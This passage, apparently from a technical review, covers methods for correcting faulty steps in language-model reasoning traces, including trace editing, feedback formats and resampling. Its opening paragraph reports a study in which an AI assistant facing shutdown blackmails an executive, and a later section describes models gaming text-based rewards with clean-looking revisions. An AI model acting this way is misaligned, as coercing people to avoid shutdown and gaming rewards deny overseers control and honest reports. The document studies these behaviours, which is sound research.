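Outside mathematics, even a stated motive may have little influence on a model's decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where an AI assistant facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Some traces included statements that the assistant's survival came first. When the researchers removed a sentence, the model often restated the idea later, so they resampled until the idea stayed out. Removing the talk of survival hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that planned the blackmail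 had more influence. Correcting only the motive, the most alarming line in the trace, would probably have left the behaviour unchanged.

The wording of an edit can distort the result in either direction. In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences left the nearby plan unaffected in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. A tester who writes the altered step by hand may therefore underestimate that step's effect.

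Editing a step's text to see whether the answer changes can overstate how much the model's original computation relied on that step, because the model may reread the edited trace and adjust. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with a more invasive test, using Qwen3-4B on chains of made-up facts to look up. The more invasive test left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at the step with activations from a run in which the step named something else. The answer changed to the predicted alternative in 76.9% of cases, against 11.3% when the replacement was at a random position. Editing the text produced the predicted change in 88.2% of cases. Both tests indicate that the model used most of the written steps in this task to produce its answers.

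### Removing faulty steps in translation

*Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) tested whether fixing an error in a model's reasoning trace improves its translation. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translated 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. In one trace, Qwen3-8B translated a chick's down as *plumilla*, a pen nib, and repeated the mistake in its final Spanish translation. A judge model found at least one reasoning error in 73% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 80% of Ministral-3-8B's.

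The researchers edited the faulty traces and had each model translate again with the edited trace in its input. Deleting the faulty step or prefacing it with words of doubt resolved fewer than 7% of Qwen3-8B's errors but 41–60% of Ministral's. Having Qwen3-8B rewrite everything from the deleted step onwards resolved 50–63% of its errors but lowered translation quality, by as much as 0.16 on the automatic measure COMET for Japanese. The most effective method was having the model write a new trace after seeing a reference translation. This resolved 72–84% of Qwen3-8B's errors and gave the most consistent gains in quality, but it requires a good translation to begin with.

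The judge's mistakes explain some of the failures. Bilingual annotators confirmed only half of the errors it had flagged for Spanish, and removing a harmless step should not improve anything. For Urdu, however, they confirmed 93%, and the light edits still resolved under 1%. Qwen3-8B may have made little use of the trace, or later steps may have repeated the wrong choice, since deleting one step does not update the steps that depend on it. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to correct all the must-change steps and compare the result with deleting only the faulty step.

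### Whether models notice the edits

A model that recognised an edit might respond to the tampering instead of to the content of the step. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models on three sets of questions. They altered half the traces and warned the models that a trace might have been changed. Accuracy at detecting the changes was generally only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not distinguishable from it. On two of the three sets, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of a trace was missing.

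The models had even more trouble locating the change. On general knowledge and science questions, they found a deleted or reworded step in only a few per cent of cases, even though they knew what kind of change to look for. They found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time. They were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than changes to other models' traces.

These results are compatible with the frequent repairs that von Recum and colleagues saw, because a model can correct a wrong number without suspecting that somebody else wrote it. The results also make edited traces a more credible test, at least for open models. The interfaces of leading proprietary models do not let users supply the start of a trace, so Napa and colleagues could not include those models, and outsiders cannot run the continuation check on them either.

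### Tasks that need the written steps

Some problems may be too long for a model to solve internally, so it has to rely on its written steps to reach the answer. The evidence partly supports this. When Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation in a trace, Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. Both models had originally solved all the problems in the test.

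How difficult a problem is depends on the model. The school problems were easy enough for Gemma to get past a corrupted step, and a stronger model might do the same with the harder ones. Training also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the inserted error in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the three main datasets. Longer problems don't always make the text more important. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's internal test, as the number of lookups rose from two to six, the share of steps that carried the answer stayed between 75% and 79% for Qwen3-4B but fell from 68.4% to 29.7% for Qwen3-1.7B.

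So a tester should choose problems near the limit of what the model can do, and check whether the model needs the trace to solve them rather than assume it does. The jar problem helps explain the method, but it is far too easy to show whether a leading model of late 2026 depends on its written steps.

### Rewarding clean revisions

Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on the content of its written reasoning can remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. Rewarding a model for clean, local revisions carries the same risk, because the model can earn the reward by changing the right lines and leaving the others alone, whether or not its answer depends on those lines.

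Models already write a lot of reasoning that has little effect on their answers. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to estimate when nine models had settled on an answer. The estimate and the written trace agreed about whether the model had reached its answer at 61.9% of steps. The most common mismatch was continued deliberation in the trace after the model had settled on an answer, and replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A reward based on the text alone would reinforce these steps as readily as steps that affect the answer.

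A developer can guard against this by measuring how often the model's answers follow altered steps, using the same problems before and after training, and keeping that measurement out of the reward. If preservation scores rise while answers follow the altered steps less often, the model may have learned to write neat revisions that its answers don't depend on. It may also have become better at repairing errors or solving the problems internally, so the developer still has to read a sample of the continuations and repeat the check on harder problems.

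## Writing feedback that identifies the fault

In the jar example, the reviewer's message was "S2 is wrong: one eighth of the jars break, not a quarter". It gives the location of the fault, the reason it is a fault and the correct fact. A reviewer can also name the kind of fault, to show whether the model should recheck the step's premises or its inference. The table sets out these four parts for the jar trace and for a faulty solution to an equation, which starts from x² = 5x (E1), divides both sides by x to get x = 5 (E2) and concludes that 5 is the only solution (E3).

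| Field | Jar trace | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | S2 | E2 |
| What kind it is | Wrong assumption | Illegal inference |
| Why it is a fault | The trader's records show that one jar in eight broke, but S2 assumes one in four | Dividing by x is legal only if x is not zero, and E1 allows x = 0 |
| What should replace it | One eighth break, which is 12 | Factor to get x(x − 5) = 0, so x = 0 or x = 5 |

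The model may have no way to get the fact that corrects the jar trace unless the feedback supplies it. In the equation, a capable model can probably find a valid replacement step once the feedback explains why the division fails. The explanation matters more in the equation than in the jar trace, because a model told only that E2 is wrong may discard x = 5, which is a correct solution.

The feedback record in *CAP-CoT* has a step number, an issue type such as "missing assumption" or "incorrect inference", and a short suggested fix. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record, in which reviewing models list the steps involved, describe what went wrong, rate its severity and quote the trace as evidence. The quotation lets a person quickly check that the trace contains the claim under criticism.

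The kind of fault is hard to label consistently. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked annotators in a pilot study to classify errors in physics solutions. Two categories received 74.5% of the judgements, and the researchers dropped the label. A clear reason why a step is wrong usually makes the kind of fault obvious without a label.

### What the location adds

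Language models in 2023 were poor at finding errors in reasoning but could often correct an error once told where it was. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. Each trace had a label showing where its first mistake was, if it had one. People with no special expertise labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right label for only 52.87% of the traces.

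To test correction separately, the researchers kept the steps before the labelled mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different version of the faulty step without explaining what was wrong, and let it continue to a new answer. This corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers on the shuffled objects task, compared with 20.4% when the model restarted at a random step. For word sorting, it corrected 23.5%, compared with 11.8%. Across the five tasks, restarting at a random step achieved between 29% and 59% of the improvement from restarting at the mistake, so a good part of that improvement came from having a second attempt. The revision is not localised, because the method also regenerates every later step, including those the mistake did not affect.

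Models in 2026 are much better at noticing that something is wrong, but they still often miss the exact step. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models solve 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, then asked eight models to look for errors without seeing the correct answers. They measured detection by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.844, and the eight models averaged 0.637. When a solution contained an error, the models identified the first false step only 26.1% of the time on average.

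People also found it hard to locate the faulty step. In the pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. These physics results are not comparable with GPT-4's 52.87%, which came from simple puzzles with unambiguous mistakes.

### What an explanation adds

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model does better when feedback explains a defect than when it only gives the location. Nemotron-3-super, an open-weight model, wrote 64 solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. A "jury" of four other models discussed each solution and flagged 877 of the 1,920 as containing at least one defect. Nemotron then retried each flagged problem twice. One retry included only the locations of the defects, and the other also included the jury's explanations and severity ratings.

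| Retry on the 877 flagged solutions | Right answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations only | 71.2% | 39.2% | 5.3% |
| Locations, explanations and severity | 76.2% | 48.7% | 3.6% |

The explanations helped in both directions. The gain was 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.1) when averaged over problems instead of solutions. Some explanations also stated the correct value, so part of the gain may have come from that value rather than the reason given. Before the retries, 57.6% of the flagged solutions had the right answer. The experiment did not include a retry without feedback, so it is unclear how much a second attempt alone would have gained.

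The prompt instructed the model to solve the problem again from scratch, to use the flagged locations to decide which steps to doubt, and not to assume that unflagged steps were correct. This is sensible when the reviewers may have missed errors, but it is the opposite of asking a model to preserve its must-keep steps. The experiment shows that explanations help a model reach the right answer, but not whether they also help it leave sound steps unchanged.

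### What the replacement adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, varied how much the feedback revealed. They took answers to 500 difficult user requests and had a model write four faulty versions of each, for a total of 2,000. Each version had a different kind of fault, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The same model wrote short comments in the style of a casual user, and two models revised the faulty answers with and without these comments. A judge model checked whether each revision had fixed the fault.

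| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle two rows each come from a smaller sample of 400 answers. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives 77.9% with the full feedback and 42.7% without, both lower than the figures in its tables. Gemini could fix most of the faults on its own and gained about three points from each extra piece of information. Qwen3-8B gained the most, about 15 points, from being told the fix.

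The researchers also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. With the feedback, the large model resolved 89% of the issues, compared with 70% without it. The small model resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. The judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator on this set, so these figures are less reliable than those for the inserted faults.

Asking a judge which of two revisions is better can hide the benefit of feedback. When Gemini fixed an inserted fault only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed version just 54.6% of the time. The revisions made without feedback included more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favour. A tester should therefore check directly whether the named fault was fixed. The study covered whole answers, not reasoning traces, and its annotators could not rule out that revisions had introduced new errors elsewhere.

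### Turning a comment into an edit

People often comment on a mistake without naming a step. In *Learning to Repair* (2021), Tandon, Madaan and colleagues trained a system called FBNet to turn such comments into explicit edits. Another model first wrote "scripts", which are lists of steps for everyday goals. One script, for writing names on cards, told the person to pick up a pen they were already holding. The user commented that good plans should not include redundant steps, and FBNet produced the edit "remove node 'pick up the pen'". An ordinary program then applied the edit, so every other step stayed unchanged.

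FBNet produced exactly the expected edit for 38% of the test scripts, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without the comments. The true success rate was higher, because many of the edits counted as wrong differed from the expected one only in wording. FBNet was good at recognising the type of edit but often put it in the wrong place, probably because the comments seldom mentioned a location. Its accuracy was highest when a step was wrong, at 63%, and only 10.5% when the comment concerned steps that could happen in any order. When the researchers substituted comments written about other scripts, overall accuracy fell to 3%.

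An explicit edit leaves the must-keep steps unchanged, but it does not update the later steps that depend on the corrected one. This was rarely a problem for FBNet because its scripts had no calculations to redo. To correct the jar trace, the system would also need a dependency graph or a model that recomputes the later steps.

### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback can come from people, from programs that check rules, from process reward models or from other language models.

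| Source | Cost | How exactly it locates a fault | What else it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High, especially for experts | Very well in simple puzzles, inconsistently in hard physics | Reasons and replacements, including facts from outside the trace |
| Rule checkers | Close to nothing | Exactly, if the fault breaks a rule the program can test | The broken rule and sometimes the correct value |
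| Process reward models | Low per trace, after training on labelled steps | A score for every step, often wrong on hard problems | Nothing |
| Other language models | About 3 to 40 cents per solution in *Reasoning Jury* | Better than process reward models, but they often miss the first error | Reasons and fixes, which may be wrong |

Rule checkers work best when the fault is visible in the step itself. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) used a computer algebra system to check every equation that LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote for a set of school arithmetic problems. Only 32.9% of the wrong solutions contained a false equation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs and she eats three. The model multiplied 16 by 3 instead of subtracting, then did the rest of its arithmetic correctly. The original jar trace would pass the same check, because a quarter of 96 is 24.

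Programmers have better automatic checks, since running a program can reveal a fault even when every line is legal. But a failing test may not show which line contains the fault. A rule checker can cover reasoning in prose only where someone can translate the steps into equations or formal logic.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace, but it does not explain its scores. Wang, Singh and colleagues compare reviewers on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people labelled every step. The score, out of 100, combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps passed. The strongest process reward models scored between 35 and 60, while GPT-5.4, prompted to review the solutions, scored 83.9. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open-weight model, discussed each solution and scored 82.3 for about 6 cents. A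 single review by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 40 cents and scored 73.7. On DeltaBench, which has longer traces, GPT-5.4 scored only 61.8.

Giving a reviewing model the correct answer can help, but if the answer key is wrong, the model may report faults that don't exist. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models correct physics solutions along with a wrong answer, which they described as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the new flags, the models blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The model being corrected would then receive false feedback that looks precise.

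Even an imperfect reviewer can be worth using. Let π be the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, R the share of those that a retry corrects, and D the share of flagged right answers that a retry spoils. A retry helps on average when πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which Hegde rearranges as

π > D ÷ (R + D)

With the jury's explanations, R was 48.7% and D was 3.6%, so retries would help if more than about 7% of the flagged solutions were wrong. With locations alone, the threshold was about 12%. The actual share was 42%. Better explanations therefore let a developer use a less accurate reviewer. In Hegde's experiment, R was only 12.3%, and even a perfect detector given the same number of retries would have raised accuracy by only an estimated five percentage points. The formula counts only final answers, so a developer who wants localised revision must also count damage to must-keep steps.

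### Choosing which step to flag

The first error is usually the one to flag. Tyen and colleagues told annotators to stop at the first wrong step, because a later step may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. In the jar trace, S3 correctly subtracts 24 from 96. If the reviewer flagged S3 and supplied 84, the trace would be inconsistent, with 24 of the 96 jars breaking and 84 being sold. Flagging S2 instead lets the model correct all the later steps.

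The first step that looks wrong may come after the real fault. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it can support the next. If the two checks disagree, their method examines that part of the trace more closely and then compares possible origins of the error. A reviewer who does not know the breakage rate might notice a problem only when the profit of 240 fails to match the trader's accounts. The reviewer should then trace S6 back through the steps it depends on until reaching S2.

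Models often fail to find the first error even when they are given the correct answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the eight models the correct answer, the models named the exact first error in 37.9% of faulty traces, up from 26.1%. They also flagged a step after the first error more often, in 34.7% of faulty traces, up from 20.9%.

Long traces often contain errors that the model later abandons. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracks which earlier steps each step uses as premises, and reports that 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. If the aim is to correct the answer, the reviewer should flag the earliest error that the answer depends on, which may not be the earliest error in the trace.

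Sometimes several steps use the same wrong premise independently. Suppose the model gets the breakage rate right in the jar trace but misreads the 10 boxes the trader shipped as 12. S1 uses the number of boxes to count the jars, and S5 uses it to work out the shipping cost. S1 is the first wrong step, but S5 does not depend on it. If the reviewer flags only S1, a model that follows the dependency graph will correct the takings to 350 and still subtract 120 for shipping, giving a profit of 230 instead of 250. The reviewer should flag the premise itself and list both S1 and S5 as steps that use it directly.

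In Nemotron's competition solutions, the jury often found long stretches of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. These made up 27.4% of the defects it found, by far the largest category. In such cases, one record that names the premise is more useful than a separate complaint about every step that depends on it. Two unrelated faults still need two records, because correcting one will not correct the other.

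## Delivering the feedback and choosing how much to regenerate

Once a reviewer has flagged S2 in the jar trace, there are four main ways to act on the flag. The reviewer can reply in dialogue, and the model writes a new trace after reading the old one and the feedback. An editor, human or automatic, can change the trace itself and let the model continue from the edited text. A program can cut the trace back to the last sound step and have the model rewrite (resample) the rest. Or the model can start again from the problem.

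| Method | What the model's context contains | What the model writes | Main risk in the jar trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in dialogue | The problem, S1 to S6 as first written, the feedback | Usually a whole new trace | The model copies 24, 72, 360 or 240 from the old trace |
| Edit and continue | The problem, the edited trace | Whatever follows the edited trace | An edit to S2 alone leaves 72, 360 and 240 in place |
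| Cut back and resample | The problem, S1 | S2 to S6 | S2 comes out the same again, or S5 comes out worse |
| Start again | The problem | S1 to S6 | Errors appear in steps that were right |

The feedback can also go into the context with any of the last three methods, and it has to go there if the breakage rate isn't in the problem.

With cutting back, the number of steps the model has to rewrite depends on where the fault is. In a 20-step trace, a fault at step 18 means writing only three steps, but a fault at step 2 means writing 19. Each round of dialogue takes more compute than the last, because the model processes all its earlier attempts again.

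### Editing the trace and continuing

Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, describe a trace-editing system for people who check public claims. A reasoning model reads documents from a search and writes a trace, a verdict such as "mostly false" and a short explanation. A fact-checker then comments in ordinary language, and a small language model, the editor, turns each comment into one of three edits:

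- **Remove** deletes a step.
- **Modify** replaces a step with a corrected version.
- **Guide** adds a short passage at the end of the trace to steer the reasoning that follows.

For modify and guide edits, the editor drafts several versions and a reward model picks one. The system then deletes the old verdict and the end-of-trace marker. The model continues from the edited text as if it had written all of it and reaches a new verdict. In the automatic tests, this cycle could run up to three times.

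In one example, the model treated an unreliable source as evidence and confused a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns. A remove edit can correct the first mistake, and a modify edit can correct the second.

Like FBNet, the editor changes only the steps that the comments call for. In the jar trace, it would put 12 into S2 but leave the line that gives the profit as 240, and the model would resume after that line.

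### The argument that editing can do more than dialogue

Sahnan and colleagues prove a theorem in favour of editing. Let e be the faulty passage, s everything in the model's context when it decides, and L(s) the expected loss, which is higher the worse the decisions are. Let L\* be the lowest expected loss the model can reach from any context without e. The theorem assumes that while e is in the context and has any influence on the decision,

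L(s) ≥ L\* + β, where β > 0

A reply in dialogue only adds text, so e stays in the context and the loss can't fall below L\* + β, however good the feedback is. An editor can delete e. Therefore

best loss with dialogue ≥ L\* + β > L\* ≥ best loss with editing

The gap β does not depend on how much information the model can absorb from the feedback.

This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that a written error keeps some influence and that this influence does harm no later text can undo. Some models do show decent evidence of lasting influence. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts lowered accuracy even after a warning, though much less in the strongest models. Other written errors seem to have hardly any influence, since Bao and Carpuat fixed few of Qwen3-8B's translation errors by deleting the faulty steps.

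The claim about harm is harder to accept, because the old step may improve the answer. A model that divided by x when solving x² = 5x is likely to do so again, and seeing that step beside a note that x could be zero may help it avoid the mistake. Sahnan and colleagues suggest measuring influence by removing the passage and checking whether the decision changes, but that test does not show whether the influence was harmful.

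The theorem also compares the best possible edit with the best possible reply, but a real editor may choose a bad edit. The proof assumes that the editor has the same limited ability to absorb feedback as a model in dialogue.

### How the two methods compared

Sahnan and colleagues tested the methods on ExClaim, a set of 987 claims from four fact-checking websites, and on 172 claims from the website Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false. The reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini simulated the expert and wrote the feedback using the published fact-check. The table gives the verdicts' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

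| Method | ExClaim | Snopes claims |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue, with the model asked to edit its own trace | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Trace editing | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Trace editing with guide edits only | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Trace editing with remove and modify edits only | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Trace editing scored highest, but its advantage over dialogue is uncertain. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.04 to 0.12 on ExClaim and from −0.001 to 0.14 on the Snopes claims, so both include zero. The gain over no feedback is clearer, at 0.07 to 0.16 on ExClaim.

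The row for guide edits is directly relevant to the theorem because that version deletes nothing, leaving every faulty step in the context. It still achieved half of the gain over dialogue on ExClaim and three-quarters of it on the Snopes claims. Differences of one or two points are too small to rely on, but these results give little support to the idea that editing works because of deletion. Continuing a single trace may itself help, since in dialogue the model sometimes lost track of which claim it was checking.

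Asking the model to edit its own trace in dialogue did worse than ordinary dialogue. The old trace stays in the context, but the model still has to write the new one token by token, so it may copy the sound steps incorrectly.

The advantage of editing was smaller with larger models. On the Snopes claims, it was eight points with a 14-billion-parameter model, four with a 32-billion-parameter model, and two with both a 70-billion-parameter model and GLM 5.2, a recent open-weight model. Size is not the only factor, since another 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo-32B-Think, gained six points. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest a similar trend, and the best models of late 2026 may gain little accuracy from editing.

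Editing has a clearer advantage if people need to read the trace afterwards. On ExClaim, the edited traces scored 0.36 for agreement with the fact-checkers' full articles, compared with 0.23 for the last trace in a dialogue. The gap is partly due to dialogue spreading its reasoning over several traces. When a model summarised the joined traces, the dialogue score rose to 0.32.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both methods and preferred editing overall. One said the editor misinterpreted a comment and made wrong edits, after which the reasoning was hard to correct. Another found dialogue easier and took a couple of rounds to realise that the trace was changing in place. Showing users each proposed edit before the model continues would help with both problems.

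### When a recorded mistake invites repetition

Small models can become more likely to repeat a mistake after reading a report of it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in models that call software tools, for instance to look up a contact. When a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the failed call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of this record as

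G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the call and its error)

G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the same call again. It was negative for all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items. They had never produced it before the failure.

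Gumaan separated the effect of the call from that of the error message by replacing the message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The error messages for tool calls made repetition slightly more likely still, perhaps because they named the tool and the argument again.

Results differed a little on a set of Python repair problems, where tracebacks (the interpreter's error reports) made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, so the models were making some use of them. The copy of the failed program had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction, and the net effect was still to encourage repetition. In both settings, the odds of each token in the failed attempt rose by a factor of about 2.8.

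Deleting the failed attempt might seem the obvious remedy, but it made repetition worse when Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 office tasks with greedy decoding.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error stay in the context | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
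| The program deletes both | 80% | 33% |
| A short description of the failure replaces both | 16% | 33% |
| Both stay, and the program blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the mistake restores the context that produced it, so under greedy decoding the model makes the same mistake again. Removing the error may therefore not be enough. This is consistent with Sahnan and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the *best* context without the error. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed call.

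Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. Blocking repeats left the success rate at 42%, while the instruction improved it without clearly reducing repetition. The test covered only one small model and 24 tasks, which is too little evidence to explain why.

It is also unclear whether large models behave this way. Among the three SmolLM2 models, the effect weakened as size increased, and a line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan declines to treat it as a prediction.

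The results apply only partly to prose, because a program can block an exact tool call, but a model can restate a wrong assumption in new words. More usefully, the models became about twice as likely to repeat a failed call when the error message quoted it a second time. A quotation in the feedback helps a person check a flag, but a small model is probably better off without it.

### Cutting back to the last sound step

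Resampling works much better when the steps kept all come before the first error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models solve problems one step at a time, find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and regenerate the solution from that step on. Three stronger models supplied the reference location of the error. Resampling reached the right answer two to four times as often when the kept steps were free of errors as when they included the first error. Some of that difference may come from the problems, because errors in hard problems are probably harder to find and harder to correct.

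Cutting back also requires a reliable way to tell when an answer is wrong. With an outside check on the final answer, the method raised accuracy by 20–40%. When the models judged their own answers with a single check, they made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues got a net gain by returning to the original answer whenever the model judged a solution wrong but could not find a faulty step, or ran out of attempts.

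A program can use the model's own token probabilities to decide where to cut a failed trace. Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization*, compare the probabilities of the tokens in a failed attempt with and without informative feedback in the context. In the jar trace, a message that one jar in eight broke should make "a quarter" far less likely while hardly affecting "96". The program cuts the trace at the step this comparison identifies, keeps the valid prefix, and has the model branch from there.

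On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 71.0% of the problems in at least one of 64 attempts with this method. It generated 360,400 tokens, compared with 735,000 for 64 independent attempts. The method also beat its competitors on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Counting any success in 64 attempts is more useful for code than for prose arguments, because tests can identify a program that works, while a user has to find the sound argument themselves.

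As in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, even a perfectly placed cut makes the model rewrite sound later steps such as S5.

### Turning the edited trace into a new prompt

An edit may fail because the edited text is still too close to the original. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Interaction* that models given an edited prefix could still write the old, wrong continuation. Their method therefore converts the edited trace into a new prompt.

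The user edits the trace directly, as in a document with tracked changes. A program compares the two versions, then trims filler and masks numbers in the steps before the edit, puts the edited text in bold, and removes everything after it except headings. Another model condenses the result, and the model that wrote the trace receives it with the original question in a new session. Because the edited reasoning is part of the prompt, the method also works with models whose interfaces show a trace but don't let users continue from an edited one.

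The researchers compared editing with dialogue on 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions. A program with access to reference solutions stood in for the user. The models solved 54.2% of the questions at the first attempt. After one round of correction, they had solved 74.9% with editing and 65.2% with dialogue, and after four rounds, 86.7% and 80.4%. Editing used about 40% fewer tokens on the questions the models eventually solved. The comparison may favour editing somewhat, because an edit supplies the replacement step, whereas a comment in dialogue may only describe the fault.

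Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a model got the targeted step right after a correction, this time on a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions.

| Model | Dialogue | Deep Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.5% | 78.2% |

The smallest model gained least here, but in Sahnan and colleagues' tests the largest models gained least. A weak model may be unable to finish the solution even from a good prompt. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of editing, so we can't tell from them how the benefit changes with model size.

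The method also preserves sound work poorly. In the jar trace, masking the numbers would hide the correct 96 in S1, and the model would have to calculate it again. The condensing model introduces its own mistakes. In a check of 617 rewritten prompts, it kept the user's correction intact in 87.2%. The correction succeeded in 89.0% of those cases and in 69.6% of the others.

### When the plan itself is bad

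The steps before a fault can all be correct and still belong to an unhelpful approach. Suppose a model is bad at dividing by fractions and has chosen a method that requires it. If a program deletes everything after the last correct step, the model has to attempt the same division again or choose a wrong operation. A different method might avoid the division.

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) use this example to explain why local repair sometimes fails. They trained LLaMA-2 models, now several generations old, to correct wrong solutions in two ways. For local refinement, the model received its draft with a marker before the first faulty step and learned to continue from the correct steps before the marker. For global refinement, it received the draft without the marker and could write an entirely new solution.

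Global refinement corrected 28.1% of the GSM8K school arithmetic problems that the 13-billion-parameter model had got wrong, and local refinement corrected 28.3%. At least one of the two corrected 41.2%, so each method fixed about 13% of the wrong drafts that the other did not. Local refinement did well when the draft contained a simple slip near the end, where a full rewrite would have risked spoiling a nearly complete solution.

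Neither version was good at recognising which drafts needed correction. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict whether a final answer was right and used it to choose among the original draft and the two refinements. This raised accuracy on all the GSM8K problems from 53% to 65%. To account for the advantage of having three candidates, they also had the same kind of model choose among three ordinary attempts. Choosing among the draft and its refinements was more accurate by up to nine points.

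In Havrilla and colleagues' global refinement, the model still reads the wrong draft when it writes a new solution. If the draft's plan is the problem, leaving the draft out makes the model less likely to follow that plan again. The new prompt should still briefly explain why the plan failed, or the model may repeat it.

### A rule for choosing

None of these experiments measured how many sound steps survived a correction, so any rule for localised revision has to be based partly on how the methods work. The first decision is whether the plan is sound. If it isn't, the model should start again without the old trace.

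If the plan is sound and the reviewer knows the right replacement, editing is the best choice. The editor should correct the faulty step and delete or recompute the later steps that depend on it. In the jar trace, that means writing 12 in S2, deleting S3, S4 and S6, and letting the model continue with S1 and S5 still in place.

If the reviewer knows where the fault is but not what should replace it, the program should delete the reasoning from the faulty step onward. The prompt should explain what was wrong without quoting the old step, and the model should sample with some randomness so that it doesn't repeat it.

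Dialogue is the fallback when nobody can edit the trace, and a strong model may do almost as well this way. Dialogue is also safer when the feedback might be wrong, because the model sees the original step beside the objection and can defend it. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a user's wrong edit and then invent reasons for it.

When it is unclear whether the plan or a single step is wrong, a developer who can reliably check answers can try both regenerating from the suspect step and starting over, then keep whichever result passes.

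## Structures that let one step be replaced

An ordinary language model has no built-in way to change step 2 of a finished trace and keep step 5. The reason is visible in the formula that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives for the probability of a whole trace, which has one factor for each step:

P(trace | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

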